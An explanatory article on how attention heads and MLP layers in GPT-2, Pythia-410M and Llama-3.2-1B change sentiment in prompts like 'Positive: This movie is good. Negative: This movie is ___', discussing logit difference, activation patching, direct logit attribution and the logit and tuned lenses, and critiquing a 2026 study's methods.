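# How attention heads in different layers share the work of changing sentiment and style

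## Attention heads, layers and the task of changing sentiment

A language model predicts text one piece at a time. After the line "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is ___", a sensible next word is "bad" or "terrible", because the label "Negative" calls for the opposite of "good". But the line also makes "good" more likely, because "good" followed "This movie is" the first time, and repeating what came before is one of the easiest ways to predict text.

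*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) examined how three small models change sentiment: OpenAI's GPT-2, Pythia-410M from the research group EleutherAI, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. It concluded that a few components called attention heads preserve the original sentiment, while other heads and components called MLP layers change it.

### From the prompt to a score for each word

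A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 treats "Negative" in the prompt above as one token but splits "Positive" into "Pos" and "itive". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that tokenizers usually merge a space into the word after it. They often split a word with no space in front, such as the first word of a text, because that form is rare. The whole prompt is 13 tokens long, plus a marker at the start.

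At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as a representation of the token and its place in the text, and every layer of the model adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. For position $i$ and layer $l$, Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

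No layer overwrites the stream. Whatever layer 2 adds is still part of the sum at layer 10, unless a layer in between happens to add its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly this, apparently to free up room.)

The attention term is itself a sum, with one contribution from each attention head in the layer. GPT-2, in its small version, has 12 layers of 12 heads. The label L7H5 stands for head 5 in layer 7, counting both from 0; some papers write 7.5 for the same head. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one head at position $i$ as

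$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that add up to 1, and they set how much the head draws from each position $j$. The head computes them anew for every text, while the matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed after training. This matrix determines whether the head copies what it draws, turns it into something else, or writes its opposite.

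The condition $j \le i$ means that a head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. In the prompt, "good" comes before "Negative", so nothing the model computes at "good" can depend on the label. The model has to combine the two at the label or later, and the result has to reach the final "is", where the model makes its prediction.

Where a head reads does not tell us what it writes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Several late heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise the score of that name. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10 in their notation, attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. All of these heads would look alike on a map of attention weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in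 *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review other reasons to distrust such maps, including experiments in which researchers drastically changed the attention pattern and got the same prediction.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a larger set of numbers called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has, applies a non-linear function to each, and turns the result back into a vector that it adds to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common picture in which each neuron detects a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. Because of the non-linear function, a neuron can respond to a combination of patterns. If the final position carries traces of both "good" and "Negative", a neuron might respond to the pair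 and raise the score of "bad", though neither trace would have done so alone. A head is less able to do this because, once its attention weights are set, its output is only a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, multiplied by a fixed matrix.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which produces one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable. Studies of this kind therefore mostly track the logit difference, which is the logit of the desired word minus that of the undesired one.

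Because the final vector is a sum, so is each logit. Ferrando and colleagues write it out as

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\Big)\, W_U$$

with every term taken at the final position, $h$ running over the heads in a layer and $W_U$ the unembedding. Each head and each MLP layer thus has a share of its own in the score of "good" and in the score of "bad", and one can compute that share. There is one complication. GPT-2 rescales the final vector before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the shares add up properly only if one treats that factor as a constant.

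### Why the order of the layers matters

The heads of one layer all work in parallel on the same input. That input contains everything that earlier layers have added and nothing from the layer itself or from later ones. A head in layer 10 can therefore use what L7H5 wrote. L7H5 cannot use anything from layer 10, because the model has finished computing layer 7 before layer 10 begins, and two heads within layer 10 cannot use each other's output either. (Once the model has produced a word it runs again on the longer text, and in that roundabout way a late layer can affect an early one. In a task that stops after a single word this never happens.)

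Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. It can change the later head's query (what the head looks for from its own position), the key at another position (how that position matches the query), or the value there (the content the head picks up if it attends to that position). Changing the query or key redirects the later head's attention, while changing the value alters only the content it moves.

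In the sentence about Mary and John, some heads change the queries of later heads. First, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads read this signal at the end of the sentence and change the queries of the later heads that copy names, so that those heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". The heads in the middle of this chain strongly affect the answer, but they do so through the heads that copy names.

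Elhage and colleagues found another example in very small models, which can be illustrated with the prompt "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is ___". An earlier head records at each token which token came just before it. A later head, working at the last "is", can then search for a position whose record matches "is" and copy the token there, "good". Elhage and colleagues call these later heads induction heads and found that they form only in models with at least two layers of attention. Induction heads are a plausible source of the pull toward copying, though Nguyen and colleagues do not test whether the heads that preserve sentiment in their models are induction heads. Copying is common even without induction heads. In a model with a single layer, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying to a significant degree.

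The architecture therefore allows, but does not guarantee, a division of labour in which middle-layer heads retrieve the label and later components act on it. A head in layer 7 also adds its output directly to the sum that the unembedding takes as input, so it may influence the result directly, through later layers, or both. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence of influence through later layers in GPT-2. When they amplified L7H5, the change carried through to the heads in layer 10.

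A circuit is a set of components, along with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it more exactly by treating the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is then a part of that graph which is responsible for the behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the task with the names has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of all the combinations of head and token position. It reproduces most of the behaviour, but it failed the hardest test they set. A circuit is therefore best read as an account of much of a behaviour, and seldom all of it.

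### Four tasks that look alike

Changing sentiment is easy to confuse with three related tasks, and findings about one do not necessarily hold for another. The main difference that matters for understanding attention heads is whether copying helps with the task.

In sentiment classification, the model reports a sentiment that the text already has. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used prompts of the form "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the right continuation is another negative word. The model only has to copy the sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the end of the text. They traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of nine heads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, look for a circuit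 when an instruction in plain language sets the task.

The task in the opening prompt is to rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment. Nguyen and colleagues define this as changing the sentiment while changing the content as little as possible, so their original and target texts differ only in the label at the front and the valenced word (the word that carries the sentiment) at the end. The task is awkward for a model because copying is right for "This", "movie" and "is" but wrong for the next word. In most of their experiments the model supplies only that last word, but in a separate test it writes the whole sentence.

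Interpreting "not" is a matter of comprehension. In "You never fail", a negative word contributes to a positive statement, and Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2's internal representation of such words moves from negative to positive over the layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, deal with a phrase like "not gas". They found that the models both suppress whatever relates to gas and build a representation of the whole phrase that favours liquids and solids, with the second mechanism more prominent.

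This confusion is a real risk because Nguyen and colleagues also have a condition they call negation. Its prompt ends "Negative: This movie is not ___", and the expected word is "good". Because the "not" already reverses the sentiment, a model can get this right by copying "good" without representing what "not good" means. Success in this condition is therefore weak evidence about how a model processes negation.

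Rewriting text in another style or tone, such as from neutral to angry or from casual to formal, is the most loosely defined of the four tasks. The change usually spreads over many words, and there may be no pair like "good" and "bad" whose logits can be compared. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) studies one part of this task, generating text that expresses an emotion. It notes that earlier methods could steer emotional tone by editing the residual stream or adding cues to the prompt, but did not explain how the model produces that tone. Whether style depends on the same kind of heads as sentiment has to be tested by experiment.

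### Why the studies use small models

Calculating each head's share of a logit takes little computation, but the share does not prove that the model depends on the head. Testing that requires disabling or altering the head and running the model again. Kadem and Zheng note that testing every head on its own in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes $L \times H$ separate evaluations. That is 144 for GPT-2 small, 384 for Pythia-410M (24 layers of 16 heads) and 512 for Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers of 32 heads). The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues gives Llama 24 layers and 16 heads, but those are Pythia's figures, and their own plots of Llama show 16 layers. Each evaluation covers many prompts, and testing heads in combination takes many more evaluations, since GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads. For models of this size, the work is still within reach of a university group. Nguyen and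 colleagues ran their analysis on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

The drawback is that the models are old or small, or both. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and OpenAI trained it only to continue text. Llama-3.2-1B is the most recent of the three. Its model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), gives a release date of September 2024 and a size of 1.23 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with the large commercial systems. Nguyen and colleagues note that GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 generate text of the opposite sentiment well, whereas GPT-2 struggles to produce examples that flip the label. A head that holds GPT-2 back may have no counterpart in a model that does the task easily, or other components may outweigh its counterpart's effect. Findings about L7H5 describe GPT-2 and can suggest what to look for in a current system, but researchers would still have to check whether it is there.

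## Choosing the prompts and the measure

The score of a head such as L7H5 always depends on the prompt and the words the researchers compare. Nguyen and colleagues combined three kinds of prompt with two ways of reversing sentiment, and measured each run by how much higher the model scored one word than another. These choices partly determine which heads appear to help or hinder the change of sentiment.

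### Six versions of the task

The minimal prompt has only labels and an adjective, so the model must infer from the labels that it should supply an opposite. The contextual prompt adds a short sentence around the adjective. The instructional prompt adds a request before the contextual prompt: "Change the sentiment of the following sentence with minimal changes."

Each prompt has a substitution version, in which the model should replace the adjective, and a negation version, in which "not" is already there and the model should repeat the adjective.

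| | Substitution | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Positive: good. Negative: ___ | Positive: good. Negative: not ___ |
| Contextual | Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is ___ | Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is not ___ |
| Instructional | The request, then the contextual prompt | The request, then the contextual prompt |
| Desired word | bad | good |
| Undesired word | good | bad |

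The minimal and contextual prompts differ in length and in how far information about the label has to move. It moves one position in the minimal substitution prompt, where the model predicts from the colon right after "Negative", and four in the contextual prompt, where the model predicts from the final "is". If the same head matters in both, its role probably does not depend on the words "This movie is". Agreement between the contextual and instructional prompts is weaker evidence of this, because one prompt contains the other.

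### The logit difference

With $T$ for a word's logit at the final position, Nguyen and colleagues write the logit difference as

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{desired}} - T_{\text{undesired}} = \log\frac{P(\text{desired})}{P(\text{undesired})}$$

The second equality holds because the softmax divides both words' exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels. A positive $\Delta T$ counts as a success and a negative one as a failure.

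In an invented example, the model gives "good" a logit of 14.0 and "bad" a logit of 12.5 after the contextual prompt. Then $\Delta T$ is 12.5 − 14.0 = −1.5, so the run is a failure, and "good" is about 4.5 times as probable as "bad". If a head adds 2 to the logit of "bad", $\Delta T$ rises to +0.5 and the run becomes a success.

The probability of "bad" is easier to grasp than its logit, but one reason to use logits is that the same change in a logit affects a probability very differently depending on where the probability starts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In logits the change is 2 in both cases, which makes it possible to compare heads across prompts.

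Probabilities can also conceal suppressing heads, which work against the desired answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed this on the task with Mary and John. They copied the output of one head at a time from a run on the original sentence into a run on an altered one, a technique called activation patching. In the altered run the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10, one of the two known to push against the right name, lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their cut-off for an important head. Using the logit difference, they found both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they found neither head using probability. A head that pushes "bad" down when "bad" is already improbable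 could be missed in the same way.

The measure can also change which part of a prompt looks important. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at the words naming the subject. Patching the last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times the effect when they measured logit difference.

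### Negation swaps the two words

Adding "not" to the prompt swaps the desired and undesired words, so the same two logits give a difference with the opposite sign. The invented logits above would now give +1.5, a success, although in practice adding "not" would also change the logits.

This swap greatly affects how the heads should be interpreted. A head that adds 1 to "good" and nothing to "bad", whatever the prompt, lowers $\Delta T$ by 1 under substitution and raises it by 1 under negation. It therefore looks like a suppressing head in the first condition and an amplifying head (one that promotes the changed sentiment) in the second. Nguyen and colleagues find that the effects of the main heads mostly reverse between the two conditions, as one would expect if the heads' outputs did not depend on "not". A head that responded to "not", by promoting "bad" without it and "good" with it, would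 have a positive score in both conditions.

However, the two conditions also differ in their final word. The substitution prompt ends in "is", which an induction head can match with the first "is", while the negation prompt ends in "not", which has no earlier match. A difference in results between the conditions could come from the different final words as well as from the swap.

### Two hundred pairs from twenty adjectives

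To test more adjectives than "good" and "bad", Nguyen and colleagues gave the model the contextual prompt with "good" in it and took the ten adjectives most likely to come next. They repeated this with "bad", which gave them a set of positive and a set of negative adjectives. They then paired every positive adjective with every negative one, making 100 pairs for the change from positive to negative and 100 for the reverse, or 200 for each prompt type. They do not list the adjectives or say whether they collected a separate set from each of the three models.

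This procedure makes it meaningful to compare two logits, because every adjective is a single token that the model is fairly likely to produce. But the sample contains only the adjectives a model is most likely to produce in one kind of sentence, so we can learn little from it about rarer words, or about sentiment expressed by a verb or a whole clause. Nguyen and colleagues themselves call the prompts "very targeted and simple".

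They describe substitution as replacing an adjective with its antonym, but few of the pairs can be true antonyms. If each adjective had exactly one antonym in the other set, 10 of the 100 pairs would be antonyms and 90 would be looser matches, such as "funny" with "terrible". This doesn't matter for testing whether the sentiment changes, since any negative adjective will do, but it would be a problem for a claim that the model finds the opposite of a particular word.

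A more serious limitation is that the pairs are not independent. Only the original adjective appears in the prompt, and its partner comes in when the researchers compute the score. With the context fixed at "This movie is", the 100 pairs in one direction therefore come from only ten different prompts, each scored ten times. Under substitution, the average from positive to negative is

$$\overline{\Delta T} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{p}\Big[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{n} T_p(n) - T_p(p)\Big]$$

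where $p$ runs over the positive adjectives, $n$ over the negative ones, and $T_p(w)$ is the logit of word $w$ after the prompt that contains $p$. The bracket gives one number per prompt, so this is really an average of ten numbers. If the model treats "great" oddly, ten pairs are affected at once. A margin of error that treated all 200 pairs as independent would be too small.

The overlap also complicates the comparison of successes with failures, which Nguyen and colleagues plot separately. The model's internal computation depends only on the prompt, so the same run on "good" can count as a success when the partner is "bad" and a failure when the partner is "awful". Some of the contrast between the two groups may therefore come from the words rather than from any difference in processing. The groups also inevitably end up on opposite sides of zero, because Nguyen and colleagues sorted them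 that way. The comparison is more useful for showing at which layer the groups begin to separate. Pythia-410M had no failures under negation with an instruction, so no comparison is possible in that condition.

### What the difference hides

Adding a third word, "great", to the invented example shows what $\Delta T$ leaves out. The desired word is "bad" and the undesired word is "good" throughout.

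| | good | great | bad | $\Delta T$ | Most probable of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14.0 | 13.0 | 12.5 | −1.5 | good |
| "bad" rises by 2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 | +0.5 | bad |
| "good" falls by 2 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 | great |
| All three rise by 2 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 14.5 | −1.5 | good |

Raising the logit of "bad" and lowering the logit of "good" have the same effect on the difference between them. But when "good" is lowered, "great" becomes the model's top prediction, so the sentiment has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately. Nguyen and colleagues report only the difference.

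Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that an intervention can raise the score just by damaging the model. If the damage makes the probabilities of all words more equal, the word that was ahead loses most. In the example, $\Delta T$ would rise from −1.5 towards 0, so the intervention would seem to have helped. But this effect alone cannot raise the score above 0, so an intervention that turns failures into clear successes is better evidence than one that only makes the failures smaller.

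The property in the last row of the table is mostly an advantage. Zhang and Nanda describe a head that raises the scores of all names in the task with Mary and John. This head is useful to the model but does not help it choose between the two names, so subtraction removes the head's effect. Subtraction also removes from $\Delta T$ the effect of a head that favours adjectives in general after "This movie is". To study such heads, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all words have moved from those in a reference run. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it also registers many changes unrelated to the task.

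Because $\Delta T$ covers only one position, it can also count a good answer as a failure. After "Negative: This movie is", the model might continue with "not good" or "a mess". Neither continuation starts with "good" or "bad", so its first word doesn't affect the score, and the run counts as a failure if "good" ranks above "bad". Nguyen and colleagues' whole-sentence test on film reviews partly makes up for this by using a classifier to check whether the sentiment flipped.

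In this task, the undesired word under substitution is always the one in the prompt, so $\Delta T$ increases both when the model turns negative and when it avoids repeating itself. Some heads lower the score of a word because it has already appeared, which is known as copy suppression. Such a head would raise $\Delta T$ even if it carried no information about sentiment.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the published version of their study of sentiment classification, use a measure that is less sensitive to this. They average over $n$ positive and $n$ negative words:

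$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[T(\text{positive}_i) - T(\text{negative}_i)\big]$$

With ten words on each side, a head that lowers only "good" by 2 moves this average by 0.2, but it moves $\Delta T$ by 2 in every pair whose original word is "good". A head that lowers positive words in general has a large effect on both. Computing both measures would therefore help distinguish heads that change sentiment from heads that only avoid repetition.

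### Counting flips and reading sentiment inside the model

Instead of averaging $\Delta T$, one can count how often it has the right sign. Nguyen and colleagues do this when they alter heads, and call the share of pairs with $\Delta T > 0$ the success rate. Tigges and colleagues count the share of cases in which the sign reverses after an intervention. Both measures are easy to interpret but ignore the size of the effect. For example, they count a change in $\Delta T$ from −0.1 to +0.1 but not a much larger change from −5 to −0.1.

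The two kinds of measure can give quite different impressions of the same experiment. Tigges and colleagues swapped Pythia-1.4B's internal activity along a single direction between positive and negative texts. They compared several ways of finding the direction, including a clustering method (k-means) and a simple classifier (logistic regression). In the results below, a 100% change in the logit difference means it kept its size but reversed its sign.

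| Texts | Method | Change in logit difference | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template reviews | Clustering | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Template reviews | Classifier | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| Real reviews | Clustering | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Real reviews | Classifier | 30.8% | 16.8% |

On the template reviews, the methods score similarly on logit difference but very differently on reversals. On the real reviews, the classifier does clearly better on logit difference but hardly any better on reversals. The two measures give different results because the number of reversals depends on how far each case's logit difference was from zero to begin with.

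The logit difference is the better measure for finding heads, because a single head rarely changes the answer on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers it to a count of flipped predictions for measuring whether an intervention worked. A count is more appropriate for the claim that an intervention changes what the model writes, but it then has to consider more than two words. The run in which "great" ranked first would be a success by Nguyen and colleagues' definition.

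A third option is to measure sentiment inside the model, without comparing output words. Tigges and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative adjectives. Projecting the stream onto this direction measures how positive or negative the model's representation is at any token, after any layer. This is the most useful of the three measures for finding where in a prompt the model represents sentiment, or for studying a text with no obvious pair of words to compare.

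A projection does not, however, show which word the model will write next. In the contextual prompt, the value should be positive at "good" and negative at "Negative", whether the model then writes "good" or "bad". The values are also hard to interpret unless they are extreme. When Tigges and colleagues used them to classify tokens in GPT-2 small, the results agreed with GPT-4's labels over 90% of the time, but only for the top and bottom 0.1% of values. Neutral words occupy most of the range in between.

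Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the measures give different results.

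## Attributing the change layer by layer

Direct logit attribution divides the whole model's logit difference among its layers and heads, giving each a positive or negative share. It requires only one run of the model and one dot product per component (multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results).

### Splitting the logit difference

The unembedding matrix holds one vector $u$ for each word, and a word's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. Leave normalisation aside for the moment, and write $x^{L}$ for the stream at the final position after the last layer. Then

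$$\Delta T = \langle x^{L}, u_{\text{desired}}\rangle - \langle x^{L}, u_{\text{undesired}}\rangle = \langle x^{L}, d\rangle, \qquad d = u_{\text{desired}} - u_{\text{undesired}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues call $d$ the logit-difference direction. A vector that points along $d$ raises $\Delta T$ and a vector that points against it lowers $\Delta T$. A vector at right angles to $d$ changes nothing, however long it is. Because the final stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added, the dot product splits in the same way:

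$$\Delta T = \langle x^{0}, d\rangle + \sum_{l}\langle \mathrm{Attn}^{l}, d\rangle + \sum_{l}\langle \mathrm{MLP}^{l}, d\rangle$$

Each attention term splits again into one term per head, which is how the next section ranks heads.

The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented model with two layers, numbered 0 and 1, and a stream of only two numbers (GPT-2 small has 768). Its unembedding vectors are (4, 0) for "good" and (3, 1) for "bad". If "bad" is the desired word, $d$ is (−1, 1), and a component's share is the second number of its output minus the first.

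| Component | Output | Adds to "good" | Adds to "bad" | Share of $\Delta T$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1.0, 0.5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention, layer 0 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP, layer 0 | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (2.0, −1.0) | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| MLP, layer 1 | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
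| Sum | (3.5, 2.0) | 14.0 | 12.5 | −1.5 | |

The model fails here because the logit of "good" ends up 1.5 higher than that of "bad". Attention in layer 1 is mostly responsible for this gap. It adds more to the logit of "bad" than any other component does, but it adds even more to that of "good".

The embedding row is for the last word of the prompt. In the contextual prompt, that word is always "is", so its embedding carries no information about the earlier adjective. Only attention heads move information between positions, so all the information at the final position about "good" and "Negative" came through them.

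### Running totals and increments

The last two columns of the table correspond to two methods that are easy to confuse. Direct logit attribution gives each component's share, while the logit lens gives the running total by applying the unembedding to the stream partway through the model. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that using it amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero.

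Each layer has two sublayers, attention and MLP. If $R_k$ is the running total after sublayer $k$ and $o_k$ is what that sublayer wrote, then

$$R_k - R_{k-1} = \langle o_k, d\rangle$$

On a graph of running totals, the height of the line is therefore the logit lens value, and each step up or down is a sublayer's attribution. The step shows whether the sublayer helps. The last MLP layer in the table helps because it raises the total by 1.0, even though it leaves the total at −1.5.

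The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library that Nguyen and colleagues used, applies both methods to GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The average logit difference over eight prompts is 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The running total shows no ability to do the task until layer 7. Attention in layer 9 then produces almost all of the rise, and the total falls afterwards. The increments show that it falls because attention in layers 10 and 11 lowers the logit difference, while the MLP layers have little effect.

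Nguyen and colleagues call their method the logit lens, but they describe the projection of the stream onto $d$ as the sublayer's contribution to the final difference. The projection includes the contributions of that sublayer and everything before it. They label the values accumulative in the caption of their GPT-2 plot, but refer to the logit difference "per layer" in the captions for Pythia and Llama. The axis for GPT-2 under substitution runs from −6 to 3 and the one for Pythia from −1.5 to 1.5. Pythia's smaller range would make sense if its plot showed increments, though its differences may simply be smaller. For all three models, they discuss what each sublayer contributes, so their conclusions concern increments.

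### The rescaling before the unembedding

GPT-2 normalises the final stream before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Ferrando and colleagues note that some newer models, such as Llama 2, skip subtracting the mean and divide by a slightly different measure of size. In both cases, only the division prevents an exact split.

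If we divide every component's output by the $\sigma$ of the finished run, the shares and the learned constant, which belongs to no layer, add up exactly to that run's logit difference. But the shares only approximate what would happen if a component were removed. Suppose $\sigma$ was 1 in the table. Without attention in layer 1, the other shares add up to +1.5, but the remaining vector might have a $\sigma$ of 0.8, which would make the logit difference about 1.9. If we ignore the learned constant, this rescaling cannot change which of the two words has the higher logit, because $\sigma$ is always positive.

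Normalisation is a bigger problem for the logit lens, because there are two ways to do it. The tutorial divides every intermediate stream by the final $\sigma$, so the steps between running totals match the attributions exactly. The library's code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), also has an option that recomputes $\sigma$ for each intermediate stream. With this option, the lens can show a step at a sublayer that wrote nothing along $d$. For example, if the stream's projection onto $d$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 2, the lens gives 1.0. If the next sublayer writes only at right angles to $d$ but doubles $\sigma$, the reading falls to 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues' formula contains no normalisation, and they do not specify which scale their plots use, so small steps in those plots are less trustworthy than large ones.

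The learned constant can matter too. In the tutorial, it raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. A similar preference for "good" over "bad" would help the model when "good" is the desired word and hurt it when "bad" is. This effect would cancel out over Nguyen and colleagues' 200 pairs, which include both directions. It may not cancel out within the successes or the failures, because sorting the pairs by outcome can separate the two directions.

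### GPT-2

In GPT-2, the running totals for successes and failures stay close through the early layers and diverge from about layer 6, under both substitution and negation. This suggests that the embedding and the first layers do not, on average, contribute much more towards the desired word in successes than in failures.

Under substitution, attention tends to lower $\Delta T$, which favours the original word, while the MLP layers tend to raise it. Attention in layer 7 is an exception and supports successful substitution. The pattern is similar for the minimal, contextual and instructional prompts, though $\Delta T$ is slightly higher for successful substitutions when the prompt includes the instruction.

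This is quite different from the task with Mary and John, where the same model made hardly any direct use of its MLP layers. One plausible reason is that a head only has to copy "Mary" from the prompt. Since "bad" is not in the prompt, some component has to produce it from other information, which MLP layers are better suited to do than heads.

Under negation, $d$ becomes $-d$, so if a sublayer writes the same vector in both conditions, its share changes sign. GPT-2's attention largely behaves this way and now raises $\Delta T$, especially in layers 9 and 10. But MLP layers 8 and 9 make large positive contributions under both negation and substitution, so they must write different vectors in the two conditions. They might be responding to "not" as a negation, to different information from the attention heads, or just to the different final word. The layer totals are not enough to tell which.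 Nguyen and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a reversal, which is accurate for attention but only partly accurate for the MLP layers.

They conclude that MLP layers typically transform the sentiment of a word while attention tends to preserve it. The totals support a weaker claim, because an MLP layer also gets a positive score if it only suppresses "good" without promoting negative words.

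### Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B

Pythia-410M has 24 layers, twice as many as GPT-2, and the same sequence appears over more layers. Under substitution, attention raises $\Delta T$ in layers 13 to 15, where the MLP layers have little effect. From layer 16 on, attention lowers $\Delta T$ and the MLP layers raise it. Attention stops helping two thirds of the way through both models, after layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 15 of Pythia. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but relative depth may be a useful guide to finding the same stage in another model.

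The reversal under negation is more complete in Pythia than in GPT-2. From layer 15 on, attention raises $\Delta T$ and the MLP layers lower it. Since the desired word is now "good", these MLP layers push the output towards "bad" over "good" even after "not". When Pythia answers correctly, it does so despite the direct effect of its later MLP layers. This fits the suspicion that the negation prompts mainly test copying. Attention in layer 15 may be an exception to the reversal, since Nguyen and colleagues also include it among the layers that help under substitution.

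Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, not the 24 layers of 16 heads that Nguyen and colleagues report. The head axis in their plots extends past 30, and they name a head, L14H30, that could not exist in a model with 16 heads per layer. The error changes how to interpret the layer numbers, because layer 14 is the second to last of 16 but would be only a little past the middle of 24.

Llama shows the same broad division under substitution, with MLP layers mainly raising $\Delta T$ and attention mainly preserving the original word. Nguyen and colleagues do not say at which layers this division begins, and they plot the results for negation without describing them. The Llama results are therefore weaker evidence than the Pythia results for a particular order of stages.

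Their circuit analysis gives somewhat different results. Attention seems to play a larger part in changing the sentiment in Pythia and Llama than in GPT-2, and Llama's MLP layers contribute less than those of the other two models. The two results are compatible because a layer's attention total is a sum over heads. In Llama, each total combines 32 heads, and those that favour the original word can offset a few that strongly favour the opposite one.

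### When early layers use other directions

The logit lens relies on the stream representing words the same way partway through a model as at the end. Belrose and colleagues report that the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction is often the input word in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it consistently gives some words too much probability and others too little. Its word probabilities, averaged over many texts, differ from the model's final ones by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence). By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia-12B by only 0.0068 bits.

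Belrose and colleagues point to two causes. Later layers may add a similar vector to every text, so replacing their output with zero would leave out something the model relies on. The way the stream represents information also drifts from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two entries that vary so much that they dominate comparisons between layers, and a smoother drift remains after removing them.

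Their solution, the tuned lens, gives each layer $\ell$ its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, which translate the stream $h_\ell$ before the usual reading:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues keep the model fixed and train only the translation, so that the resulting probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Across the Pythia models, the tuned lens predicted the next word better than the logit lens. The researchers also removed the directions in the stream that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. This suggests that the lens uses much of the same information as the model.

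For the sentiment task, drift is the more serious of the two problems. Averaging over both directions of change largely cancels a fixed preference for "good" over "bad", but it does not cancel drift. A model could represent "the answer should be negative" in an early layer along a direction that the unembedding ignores, and only later turn it into a higher logit for "bad". The running total would stay flat until then. So when GPT-2's successes and failures look alike before layer 6, the difference between them is not yet visible in the logits for output words, but it could already be present in another form.

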